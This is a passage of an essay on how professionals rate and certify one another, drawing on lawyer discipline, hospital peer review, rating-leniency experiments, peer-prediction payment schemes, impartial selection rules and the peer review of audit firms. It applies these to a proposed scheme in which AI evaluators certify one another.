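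The State Bar disclosed in 2022 that it had received 205 complaints about Girardi over four decades, many of them about clients' money. It had never publicly disciplined him before the scandal broke. He also kept his standing after a federal appeals court formally reprimanded him in 2010 over false statements in a case about Nicaraguan farm workers. In December 2020 Edelson, a Chicago law firm that had worked with him for families of people killed in a plane crash, told a federal court that he had not passed on the families' settlement money. California disbarred him in 2022. A federal jury convicted him in 2024 of a fraud that had cost clients about $15 million, and a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

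Clients evidently could not tell from Girardi's good reputation whether their money was safe with him. His admirers may not have known about the complaints, which the State Bar keeps confidential until it files charges. But some clients had sued him in open court, and the reprimand was public. A rating company that relied on the State Bar to report dishonest lawyers would have seen a clean record. In 2023 the State Bar published an outside investigation, which found that Girardi had cultivated the bar's staff and officials with gifts, meals and travel, and that some of them had influenced how the bar handled complaints against him.

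Girardi's case doesn't show how often this happens. It drew attention because he was both celebrated and crooked, while celebrated lawyers with ordinary complaint records go unreported. Lawyers with thousands of clients will also collect more complaints than those with fifty, even if all are equally honest. A proper test would compare upheld complaints per client for every lawyer in the Hall of Fame with those for similar lawyers outside it.

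California's Rule 8.3 took effect in August 2023. It requires lawyers to report another lawyer without undue delay when they know of credible evidence that he has committed a crime, acted dishonestly or misappropriated money in a way that raises a substantial question about his honesty or fitness. The rule might have prompted more of Girardi's colleagues to speak up, but the State Bar already had 205 complaints, and more would have helped only if it had acted on them. Edelson's lawyers practised in Illinois, where they had long had a duty to report. But the firm was also trying to recover its own fees from Girardi, so the duty may have had little to do with its decision to speak up.

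### Patrick v. Burget and attacks on rivals

Peers can also report a good colleague, or use a colleague's real weakness as a pretext. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, a small Oregon town with one hospital. He was first employed by the Astoria Clinic, whose doctors made up most of the hospital's staff. In 1973 he turned down a partnership there and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors mostly stopped dealing with him, and sometimes sent patients to surgeons 50 miles away rather than to him.

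In 1981, at the request of a surgeon from the clinic, the hospital's executive committee moved to end Patrick's privileges on the ground that Patrick's care was below standard. A clinic doctor who had earlier complained about him chaired the hearing. Patrick asked the panel's members to testify about any personal bias against him, and they refused. He resigned before they could decide, because losing his privileges would have damaged him more than resigning.

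He then sued under the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to band together against a rival. The jury awarded him $650,000, which the law tripled. A federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith but threw out the award, reasoning that Oregon's policy of encouraging peer review protected them. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously reinstated Patrick's victory because no state official actually supervised the hospital's decisions.

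The verdict does not prove that Patrick was a good surgeon. A panel of rivals can have bad motives and still judge a surgeon's patient care correctly, and outsiders then can't tell whether it did. AI evaluation is a similarly small field. If two firms dominate a type of testing and supply most of the qualified raters, a third firm that fails its review will have the same complaint as Patrick, whether or not its tests are any good.

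### Legal protection for reviewers

Doctors warned that after a verdict like Patrick's nobody would agree to review a colleague. So the law that created the Data Bank also protects hospitals and reviewers from damages if they reasonably believe they are acting to improve care, make a reasonable effort to find the facts, give the doctor notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe the facts justify the action. Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise. People who give information to a review are protected too, unless they know it is false. The law's model for a fair hearing excludes the doctor's direct economic competitors from the panel, which would have disqualified the panel that heard Patrick's case.

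Reviewers' legal protection is strong. A Texas jury awarded the heart specialist Lawrence Poliner $366 million in 2004 over the suspension of his hospital privileges. The trial judge cut the award sharply, and an appeals court threw out the rest in 2008 because the reviewers had immunity. Courts mostly consider whether the action was reasonable on the facts available, not the reviewers' motives. This spares honest reviewers a trial over their intentions, but it also protects a malicious competitor who has assembled plausible evidence.

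Most states also have laws that stop patients who sue for malpractice from obtaining the records of a hospital's peer review, though the details vary. Defenders argue that reviewers will not write down a colleague's mistakes if the notes may later appear in court, so the hospital would learn less and patients would be worse off. Critics reply that secrecy lets a hospital know about a dangerous surgeon for years without patients finding out, and that a doctor facing a biased panel may be unable to prove the bias. Secrecy also prevents researchers from checking whether peer review works.

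Secrecy should reassure the doctors in the survey by DesRoches and colleagues who fear retribution, and the researchers recommend protecting reporters' identities. But secrecy does nothing to persuade those who assume that someone else has reported, and it may discourage those who think nothing will happen, since they never see the result. The researchers therefore also suggest telling reporters in confidence what came of their report, which a certifier could do at little expense.

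In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the US Supreme Court ordered a university to hand over confidential reviews of a professor to a discrimination inquiry. The justices accepted that disclosure might make some reviewers less candid, but thought others would simply support their opinions with specific examples. Florida's voters went further in 2004 and gave patients access to hospitals' records of harmful incidents, including peer reviews. A fair test of whether openness silences reviewers would be to compare how many doctors Florida's hospitals disciplined before and after the change with the figures for neighbouring states.

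The federal immunity and state secrecy laws for hospitals do not cover AI evaluators. A rater who told a certifier that a competitor had hidden a dangerous result could face a defamation suit and would have only the ordinary defences. The certifier could require applicants to waive claims over honest ratings, but it could not promise raters that a court would never order it to reveal their names.

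## Theory and experiments on honest rating

A rater who knows of a colleague's fault has to decide whether reporting it is worth the risk. Let b be what she gains by reporting, such as a clear conscience or a safer profession. Let p be the chance that the colleague finds out who reported him, and c what his retaliation would cost her. If retaliation is her only worry, she reports the fault when

b > p × c

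Confidentiality works by lowering p, and does so much better in a large profession than in a small one. Suppose an evaluator would lose a $50,000 contract if a former business partner learned that she had criticised him. If 50 people could have written the criticism and he can only guess, p is 0.02 and reporting costs her $1,000 on average. With five possible critics, the cost rises to $10,000. If the criticism mentions a test that only two of the five worked on, the cost rises to $25,000, even though the organiser has kept its promises.

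Instead of guessing, the partner may also refuse to work with any of the five, which he could hardly do with fifty. Averages can also reveal individual ratings. If a published score falls from 4.5 to 4.15 when the tenth rating is added, the tenth rater must have given a 1.

The condition leaves out two other influences on a rater. She may not want to damage a colleague's career even if nobody could trace the rating to her, and she may benefit from reporting a fault that does not exist.

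### When ratings have consequences

Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, combined 22 studies of workplace ratings. Scores were 0.25 standard deviations higher when raters believed the scores would decide matters such as pay or promotion than when they believed the scores were for research or staff development. After a correction for random error, the difference was 0.32, enough to move an average performer to about the 63rd percentile.

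The difference was 0.41 in real workplaces but only 0.09 in laboratories, where scores have no real consequences. It was also larger when managers rated subordinates (0.40) than when subordinates rated managers (0.09). Jawahar and Williams give no separate figure for peers. Results also varied so much between studies that in some settings real stakes may make raters harsher.

Forced-choice forms, which make raters choose between statements, were invented to make deliberate inflation harder, and they may reduce this leniency a little. The difference was 0.34 on ordinary rating scales and 0.18 on forced-choice forms. But only three studies used forced choice, and the gap between the formats could be due to chance.

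### Raters whose names are known

In a 1994 field experiment by David Antonioni, employees rated their managers either anonymously or by name. Those who gave their names rated their managers higher. The managers preferred the named ratings.

*Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) suggests that bad work benefits most from this kind of leniency. Business students played the supervisor of a fictitious clerk whose work was either moderately poor or very good. Students rated poor work more leniently if they expected to give the clerk feedback or had seen his rating of himself, and those in both situations gave the highest scores. A certifier should probably not show raters what candidates have written about their own strengths.

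Anonymity can make criticism easier to dismiss. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* reports that managers changed their behaviour less after voluntary criticism from subordinates if it was anonymous. Making feedback mandatory weakened this effect. Managers may suspect that anonymous volunteers have a grudge, but that is harder to believe when everyone had to answer.

It also matters who knows the rater's name. Doyle's *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance* distinguishes accountability that encourages appeasement from accountability that encourages accuracy. A rater who must face the candidate has reason to appease him, whereas having to explain her score to an organiser gives her reason to get it right. Jawahar and Williams cite research suggesting that this second kind of accountability may reduce leniency. A confidential scheme can provide it without the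 first kind, but only if the organiser asks raters to justify their scores.

Some evidence supports full openness. *The peer review game* describes an online experiment by Leek and colleagues in which authors and reviewers cooperated more when reviewers' behaviour was public, since others could then reward them for reviewing. Openness may well get more people to do their share of the work, but that doesn't mean they would be franker about a named colleague.

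### Raters who compete with the people they rate

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007; final version 2010) reports an experiment on how competitors rate one another. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated the quality of one from each pile on a scale from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier, who had nothing to gain, later assessed all the envelopes for comparison with the students' ratings.

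In some groups, students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In other groups, the most productive student also won a $25 bonus. An experimenter alone decided the pay in some of these bonus groups, while in the rest, pay depended on the average assessment by the experimenter and the seven rivals.

| How students earned money | Envelopes made | Quality-adjusted output, by the letter carrier | Quality-adjusted output, by the other students | Accurate counts by other students |
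|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | Almost 80% |
| Bonus, decided by the experimenter | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 | Under 60% |
| Bonus, decided partly by rivals | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 | Under 50% |

Without a bonus, students were, if anything, generous to one another. When their ratings could decide who won a bonus, they credited rivals with about a fifth less than the letter carrier did. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing. Students undercounted mainly for rivals who had made more envelopes than the rater, so the best workers lost the most.

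Students also underrated rivals when there was a bonus but their ratings had no effect on who got it. This underrating was nearly half as large as in the groups where ratings counted, though it was only marginally significant. If it is real, competition alone makes people less fair, and a certifier could not fix that just by ensuring that raters gain nothing from a low score.

The threat of unfair ratings also made students work less. They made about 2.5 fewer envelopes when rivals helped decide the bonus than when the experimenter decided alone. Most of those who cut back on quality-adjusted output expected dishonest counts. A good evaluator who expected her competitors to mark her down might similarly see little point in doing extra work to impress them, or in applying at all.

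Most of the students knew only one or two others in the room and would not need their help later. Evaluators have longer relationships, which could make them kinder or give them grudges. In another laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, people sabotaged each other more when the gap between winners' and losers' pay was larger, and less when the researchers called the behavior "sabotage". A rating form could easily describe false low scores just as bluntly.

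Experts often disagree honestly about the quality of an AI evaluation, whereas envelopes are easy to count. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied work with no right answer. Participants (144, according to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*) created pictures and reviewed one another's entries for exhibitions. Competition made the pictures more innovative and varied, but it also led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers.

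When raters agree less, a certifier needs more of them. If rivalry reduced the reliability of a single rating from the 0.175 implied by Ramsey's figures for doctors to 0.10, a certifier would need 21 raters instead of 11 to reach a combined reliability of 0.70. Extra raters would not remove the unfairness, though, if they all competed with the candidate.

### Public and private ratings

Customers rarely compete with the people they rate, but their ratings can still become useless if almost everyone gets a high one. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online market where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and design. Workers' average public rating rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. By the end of that period, 85 percent of jobs got a perfect score.

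Ratings may have risen because workers improved, so Filippas and colleagues also examined employers' written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later ones. By 2016 the model predicted an average of 4.25 stars from the comments, while employers were giving 4.86. The researchers estimate that lower standards account for about two-thirds of the rise. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

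The market also asked employers privately whether they would hire the worker again. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 percent gave the same worker four or more stars in public. Almost no employers rated a worker well in private and badly in public. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slowly.

In March 2015 the market started to publish each worker's average private score, but updated it only after every five new ratings, so workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise immediately, although the written comments did not become much more positive. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, but it was still widening more than a year later.

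Fear of retaliation explains little of this, since p was close to zero. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers simply did not want to hurt a worker's prospects. If g stands for this reluctance, the condition for reporting a fault becomes

b > p × c + g

Confidentiality lowers p but not g, which grows with the harm that a bad rating does. An evaluator who would readily give a friend a low score in a survey might be unwilling to do so if the friend would lose her certificate and most of her income. Filippas and colleagues mention another possibility, that workers told employers how much the private score now mattered. A certifier could forbid candidates to lobby raters, but raters might still be reluctant to harm candidates they like.

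Whether inflation eventually stops depends partly on how much a bad rating hurts a worker as standards fall. In the researchers' simplified model, a job turns out either well or badly and earns one of two ratings. Suppose half of the workers do a job well 80 percent of the time, the other half do so 20 percent of the time, and employers pay what they expect the work to be worth. If everyone rates honestly, a worker earns 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a difference of 0.36. If nearly everyone gives good ratings regardless, a good rating carries hardly any information, and a worker who gets one earns about 0.50. A worker with a bad rating still earns 0.32, so the difference shrinks to about 0.18. Raters then have less reason to lie, which slows the inflation.

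When most workers on a five-star scale have five stars, a four becomes a warning instead of praise. A rater who doesn't want to harm a worker must then give a five, which makes fours rarer and even more damaging.

In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) describe an experiment they ran with Airbnb to get franker ratings by changing when people saw them. Some guests and hosts could read the other side's review before writing their own. For others, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had written one or the deadline had passed. With hidden reviews, guests wrote negative comments 12 percent more often and hosts 17 percent more often. But guests gave 31 percent fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they could no longer retaliate against a host who had criticised them.

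These are relative changes in rare events, and the guests' average rating fell by only 0.25 percent. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that the change did not reduce adverse selection, in which poor hosts or guests keep doing business because others cannot tell them from good ones. Slightly franker ratings were evidently not enough to change whom people dealt with. Hiding the reviews is still worthwhile for evaluators who rate one another, because it costs nothing and removes the easiest form of retaliation.

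In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer raised the review rate by 70 percent and lowered the share of five-star ratings by eight percentage points, so guests who had stayed silent were less satisfied than those who reviewed without a prompt. Colleagues who ignore a certifier's survey may likewise have a lower opinion of the candidate than those who answer, and a certifier that stops counting once it has enough answers, as Martindale-Hubbell does, would miss their views.

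Paying for more reviews may not help, however. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied coupons offered to guests for reviewing listings that had no reviews, and found that transaction quality fell for the sellers of those listings.

### Paying raters who agree

A certifier could instead pay raters for honesty. It usually cannot check a rating against the truth, but it can compare raters with each other, an approach economists call peer prediction.

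Suppose two raters examine every candidate's work. Each judges the work good 70 percent of the time, and they agree 80 percent of the time, so both judge it good in 60 percent of cases and bad in 20 percent. If the certifier pays each rater 1 whenever their reports match, honest raters earn 0.80 on average, but they would earn 1.00 if both always wrote "good" without looking.

Honesty is still an equilibrium here, meaning that neither rater gains by abandoning it while the other stays honest. A rater who sees bad work knows that the other rater also sees it in two out of three such cases, so she does best to write "bad". But always writing "good" is also an equilibrium, and it pays more for less work.

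When faults are rare, paying raters for matching reports can make it less profitable to report a fault than to hide it, because a rater who saw one may still expect the other to have missed it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this in 2005 by treating each report as a forecast of the other rater's report. In the example, "good" counts as a forecast that the other rater will write "good" with a probability of 0.86, and "bad" as a forecast of 0.33. If the pay is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast and the other rater is honest, a rater who saw bad work expects 0.78 if she reports it and 0.50 if she writes "good".

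Raters still have an incentive to agree on an uninformative answer. Two honest raters earn 0.85 on average under this rule, while two who always write "good" earn 0.98. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out this weakness in the 2005 scheme, where truth-telling is only one of many equilibria and raters can earn at least as much in uninformative ones.

Later schemes deduct the matches that raters would get without looking at the work. The certifier compares one rater's report on a candidate with the other's report on a different candidate, and subtracts that match rate from the rate at which the two match on the same candidate. Honest raters would match across different candidates 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the time, so they keep 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. Raters who always write "good" match every time in both comparisons, so they keep nothing. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves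 that, with two possible answers, raters earn zero under such a rule whenever both use uninformative strategies.

| What both raters do | Matches on the same candidate | Matches across candidates | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what they saw | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Always write "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Write the opposite of what they saw | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Write "good" if the candidate has a famous employer (70% do) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

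Raters who report the opposite of what they think earn as much as honest raters, but they have no reason to prefer doing so. Rating candidates by whether their employer is famous is much more dangerous, because it earns almost twice as much as honesty and doesn't require examining the work. The rule rewards any information that two raters share, and raters agree more about a candidate's public reputation than in their private judgments of her work. The physicians who chose the "best" heart surgeons may have relied on reputation, and no payment for agreement would have corrected that.

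The reward for honest work also depends on how well honest raters agree. It equals the numerator of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, and the example corresponds to a kappa of 0.52. The doctors who reviewed case records in Forster's study had a median kappa of 0.26. With the same share of "good" answers as in the example, their reward would have been 0.11, which is small for reading a long file. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated such schemes on three million student assessments from the online course platform edX. They also found that the gain from effort was fairly small, because the students often disagreed.

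Rating integrity is a harder problem. Suppose that 3 percent of all reports call a candidate dishonest, and that only one colleague knows that a particular candidate suppressed a finding. The other raters are no more likely than usual to call him dishonest. Under simple matching, the colleague expects 0.97 for writing "honest" and 0.03 for telling the truth. After the deduction she expects zero either way, so she no longer loses by telling the truth but has no incentive to do so. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a similar failure in an AI-assisted research project that tried to use peer prediction to elicit honest grades. The project's internal reviewer rejected the plan because a grader's payment did not depend on what that grader had observed.

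### What people did when paid to agree

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled experiment on peer prediction. People recruited online played repeated rounds against one another and were shown what each combination of reports would earn. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, players quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more. Players whose pay did not depend on their reports told the truth more often.

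The experiment was a hard test in one respect, because nobody asked the players to be truthful or told them that honesty was also an equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) makes this objection and adds that players only had to report a signal they had been shown. People who need hours to form an opinion may not bother without pay. But a few colleagues who rate each other every year would find it easier than strangers to settle on a profitable lie.

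Results from India are more encouraging. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of small businesses to rank their neighbours, then gave cash grants to randomly chosen owners. The average return on the grants was 9.4 percent a month, compared with an estimated 24 to 30 percent for owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third. This is unusually good evidence that peers know something valuable about one another. The neighbours distorted their answers when these could affect who got money, but simple incentives, including peer-prediction payments, made the answers more truthful.

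The payments may have worked better here than in the experiment by Gao and colleagues because these neighbours did not play repeated rounds with a table showing what a shared lie would earn. An AI certifier would fall between these two cases. Its raters would be busy professionals who might never study the payment formula, but some of them design incentives for a living and would see the flaw at once.

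Another Indian experiment, *Paying for the Truth*, tested peer prediction alongside a rule that pays raters according to a later check of their reports. Farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that their answers would determine cash prizes. Where a certifier can afford such checks, paying by them is safer in principle than peer prediction, because two raters who agree on a lie both lose money when the check exposes it. A certifier of AI evaluators could check reports by repeating some of the candidate's tests.

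*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models, scoring a language model by how much its answer helps another model predict the remaining models' answers. The method resisted deception even when supervision was weak. This doesn't show that the method would work on human evaluators, who can agree on their answers in advance.

### Keeping raters from helping themselves

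If a certifier has only a few places to award, or grades on a curve, an evaluator can improve her own chances by marking others down. Theorists call a selection rule impartial if an evaluator's ratings cannot affect her own selection. A fixed pass mark is impartial as long as nobody rates herself, because the scores an evaluator gives others don't affect her own, but it is much harder to select the best few impartially.

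In *Sum of Us*, Noga Alon and colleagues (2011) showed why. Suppose Ann and Bea compete for one place, each approves of the other, and the rule selects Ann. If Bea then withdraws her approval, an impartial rule cannot let this change help her, so Ann still wins, although she now has no approvals and Bea has one. However many candidates there are, every impartial rule that must fill a fixed number of places without using chance can select only candidates with no approvals when another candidate has some.

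The certifier can do better by using chance. It can toss a coin for each candidate to divide them into two groups, let only the first group vote, and select the member of the second group with the most votes. Voters cannot be selected, so their votes cannot help them win. The candidate with the most approvals overall has a one-in-two chance of being in the second group, and on average half of her supporters are in the first. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many approvals as the most popular candidate. This guarantee is weak when selecting one candidate, but Alon and colleagues found related rules that come much closer to the best choice when selecting many.

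In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) studied groups in which each member nominates one other. They proved that no impartial rule that avoids chance can guarantee both that anyone nominated by all the others wins and that anyone nominated by nobody loses. They also proved that if such a rule counts the votes without regard to who cast them, the votes cannot affect the result. An organiser who wants an impartial choice must therefore know who voted for whom or leave part of the choice to chance, which is another reason to prefer confidential ratings to anonymous ones.

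This theory assumes that people care only about whether they themselves are selected. Real evaluators also care about their friends and about how many certified competitors they have. A firm that already holds a certificate gains customers when a rival fails, even if its rating of the rival doesn't affect its own status.

Impartial rules also don't stop people from trading favours. Suppose each half of the candidates judges the other half, and Ann and Bea are in different halves. Ann's vote for Bea cannot directly help Ann, but she can offer it in exchange for Bea's vote. If only one half votes, Bea can return the favour next year or persuade a friend to do so. Three people can also vote in a circle, each helping the next, so that no two of them exchange votes. Rings of reviewers at machine-learning conferences have made similar arrangements. A certifier can make this harder by assigning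 raters at random and varying the assignments, but in a small field the same people will soon be matched again.

Secrecy offers some protection here, much as a secret ballot makes buying votes risky. If Bea never learns what score Ann gave her, she cannot tell whether Ann kept her side of the bargain, so Ann can promise a five and give an honest three. The protection disappears if the certifier publishes individual scores with details that identify the raters, or if Ann can show Bea a copy of her form.

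## Studies of auditors checked by peers, regulators and back-checks

Accounting is the closest precedent for a scheme in which AI evaluators certify one another. An auditor examines a company's accounts for investors who cannot see the books, and the company pays the fee. For about 25 years, American audit firms reviewed one another's work. Researchers have compared the results of those reviews with clients' choices, malpractice claims and independent inspectors' later findings.

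### How American audit firms reviewed one another

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) started voluntary peer reviews in 1977, after corporate frauds prompted calls in Congress for government inspection. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) recounts that members voted down compulsory reviews once, then accepted them in 1988, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, was threatening to send its own inspectors. The Public Oversight Board (2002), which supervised the programme for firms with publicly traded clients, counted about 1,200 member firms with some 17,000 such clients.

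Each firm had a review every three years and could choose a team picked by the AICPA, an association of accounting firms, or another audit firm as its reviewer. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, and another audit firm did 914 of them. The AICPA did not let two firms review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had. As they describe it, the ban would not have stopped three firms from reviewing one another in a circle.

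Reviewers interviewed staff and read the working papers from a sample of audits, but they did not repeat any of the work. They assessed whether the firm had sound procedures for staying independent of clients, training staff, accepting clients, carrying out audits and monitoring itself, and whether it followed them. The AICPA barred them from testing any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they could not examine some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

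Firms could also prepare for the visit. In a survey by Russell and Armitage that Löhlein cites, almost half of the firms said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audits were reviewed, and most of those firms picked audits that were unlikely to draw criticism.

The reviewer gave the whole firm one of four opinions. The AICPA put that opinion in a public file without naming the clients whose audits had problems.

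| Opinion | Weaknesses found | Firms | Average change in number of clients over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None that were significant | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | Serious (34 firms) or very serious (7 firms) | 41 | −6.8% |

The reviewers were less generous than doctors rating colleagues in questionnaires. They reported at least one weakness in more than half of the firms, but rarely called a weakness serious. One firm that got an adverse opinion had done substandard work in five of the six audits the reviewer checked.

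Of the 1,125 weaknesses in the sample, 63 percent concerned how firms carried out audits and only 5 percent concerned independence, integrity and objectivity. Firms may have had few problems of that kind, but reviewers who read files and interview staff by appointment are also unlikely to find out that a partner gave in to a client.

### Whether the opinions meant anything

Changes in client numbers suggest that some companies took the opinions seriously. Of the 41 firms with a modified or adverse opinion, 12 lost clients on net in the following year and two gained clients on net. Hilary and Lennox found no link between the opinions and client changes in the year before publication, which makes it less likely that clients left because they already knew the firm was bad. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, but not to those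 they could have noticed earlier.

Surveys at the time were less encouraging. In one, only 28 percent of companies' audit committees had looked at the peer review before choosing an auditor. The two findings are compatible, since a minority of attentive clients is enough to cause changes of a few percent.

Clients can be wrong, so their departures do not prove that the opinions were accurate. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) used a stricter test. In 158 files from a company that insured local and regional accounting firms, firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews were more likely to face malpractice claims alleging negligence. Firms with poor reviews also tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients.

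This is some of the best evidence that professionals can judge one another's work. But a claim is only an accusation of a bad audit, and because the reviews were public, an unfavorable one may have encouraged some clients to sue.

Independent inspectors later found more weaknesses at audit firms that had done badly in peer review. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, showed this using 545 reports by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which took over the checking of public companies' auditors. But the inspectors probably knew the peer review results and may have looked harder for problems where they expected them. The board seems to have used those results to decide which firms to inspect first. Of the firms with an earlier review that it inspected in 2004, 12 percent had a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in the next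 two years.

### Friendly reviewers and local rivals

Audit firms could choose their reviewers, and they seem to have used that freedom to replace reviewers who gave them poor opinions. In the 907 pairs of consecutive reviews that Lennox and Pittman studied, 18 of 26 firms (69 percent) switched reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 32 percent of the other firms. Hilary and Lennox read the letters that firms had to write in reply to their reviews, and none disputed the findings, which suggests that firms weren't switching because reviewers had treated them unfairly.

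In *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, Anantharaman (2012) tested whether peer reviewers were lenient by comparing 407 audit firms' last peer review with their first PCAOB inspection report. Firms that picked their own reviewer, or whose reviewer probably had earlier ties to them, tended to do better in the peer review than in the inspection. Reviewers who knew the relevant industry were less likely to be this lenient.

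Nearby reviewers were tougher. Hilary and Lennox found that reviewing firms gave worse opinions to firms they competed with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national firms or if they had offices within 50 miles of each other. The effect was weaker when they extended the distance to 150 miles. In Anantharaman's data, reviewers from the same area were even harsher than the later inspectors.

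This may differ from the experiment in which students undercounted their rivals' envelopes, where a letter carrier's count showed that the students were wrong. Anantharaman's further analysis suggests that local reviewers knew more about the firms, and Hilary and Lennox were more concerned about the opposite risk, that clean opinions from reviewers who did not compete with the firms misled clients. The PCAOB reports cannot settle the matter, because the inspectors came later and sampled different audits. An AI certifier that bars every competitor from reviewing would therefore avoid some unfair criticism but might also lose its best-informed critics. It could instead include a competitor as one of several reviewers, as long as the applicant doesn't choose the others.

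### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $1 million a week in audit and consultancy fees from Enron the year before, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001). A rival, Deloitte & Touche, was then doing Andersen's regular peer review. Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, supported extending the review to the firm's office in Houston, where Enron was based, and the Public Oversight Board sent three or four staff to observe.

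The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Andersen passed a review in which Deloitte examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte had also done the previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) describes how Deloitte this time criticised the documentation of some procedures, communication with audit committees and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for their accounts. Deloitte did not consider these problems serious enough to modify its opinion. Soon afterwards Andersen admitted that employees had shredded Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies later that year.

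Deloitte's opinion could have been correct, because it concerned Andersen's procedures as a whole, and a firm can do hundreds of adequate audits and one disastrous one. If a firm has 2,400 clients, a random sample of 240 has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular client. The rule about lawsuits may also have kept the Enron audit out of the sample, because investors had been suing over Enron since the autumn. But readers who saw that Andersen had passed could hardly be expected to know this.

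Deloitte was also a direct competitor, so Hilary and Lennox's results suggest it would be harsh. However, only five firms were large enough to audit the biggest companies, and they had few possible reviewers of similar size apart from one another. All five wanted to keep the government out, which gave each a reason not to expose another. SEC staff had already drafted a report finding that the final assessments in these firms' peer reviews often ignored major mistakes. CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), summarising the Wall Street Journal, says that the SEC abandoned the draft after Harvey Pitt, a lawyer who had worked for all five, became its chairman. According to the article, there was no specific evidence that Pitt had cancelled it.

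### Inspection by the PCAOB

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Fees on public companies fund it, and the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget. Firms cannot choose their inspectors, who work for the board and not for an audit firm. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years. The AICPA's peer reviews continue, mainly for the audits of private companies. (Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI would follow the PCAOB's example.)

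These inspections give the public limited information about audit firms. The board publishes the serious faults it finds in individual audits but gives the firm no overall grade. By law, it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. The number of published faults is hard to interpret because inspectors sample more audits at larger firms. Firms with one public client averaged 0.5 faults per report and those with at least 100 averaged 10.5, even though large firms generally do better audits.

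Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not respond to these reports. Among firms with several published faults, 34 percent had a net loss of clients in the following year and 32 percent had a net gain. Peer reviews had influenced clients mainly through the overall opinion and the criticisms of quality controls, neither of which the PCAOB publishes. Lennox and Pittman concluded that the public knew less about audit firms under the new system, even though its inspectors were more independent.

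Several later studies found otherwise. Löhlein's review of 47 papers on the two systems cites a study of 748 inspections and another of 521 firms. Both found that clients were more likely to dismiss a firm after a bad report. The second study counted only cases in which a client's accounts had broken accounting rules, whereas Lennox and Pittman had counted all published faults alike, so clients may ignore minor faults and respond to serious ones. A study of share prices also found that investors reacted to the reports.

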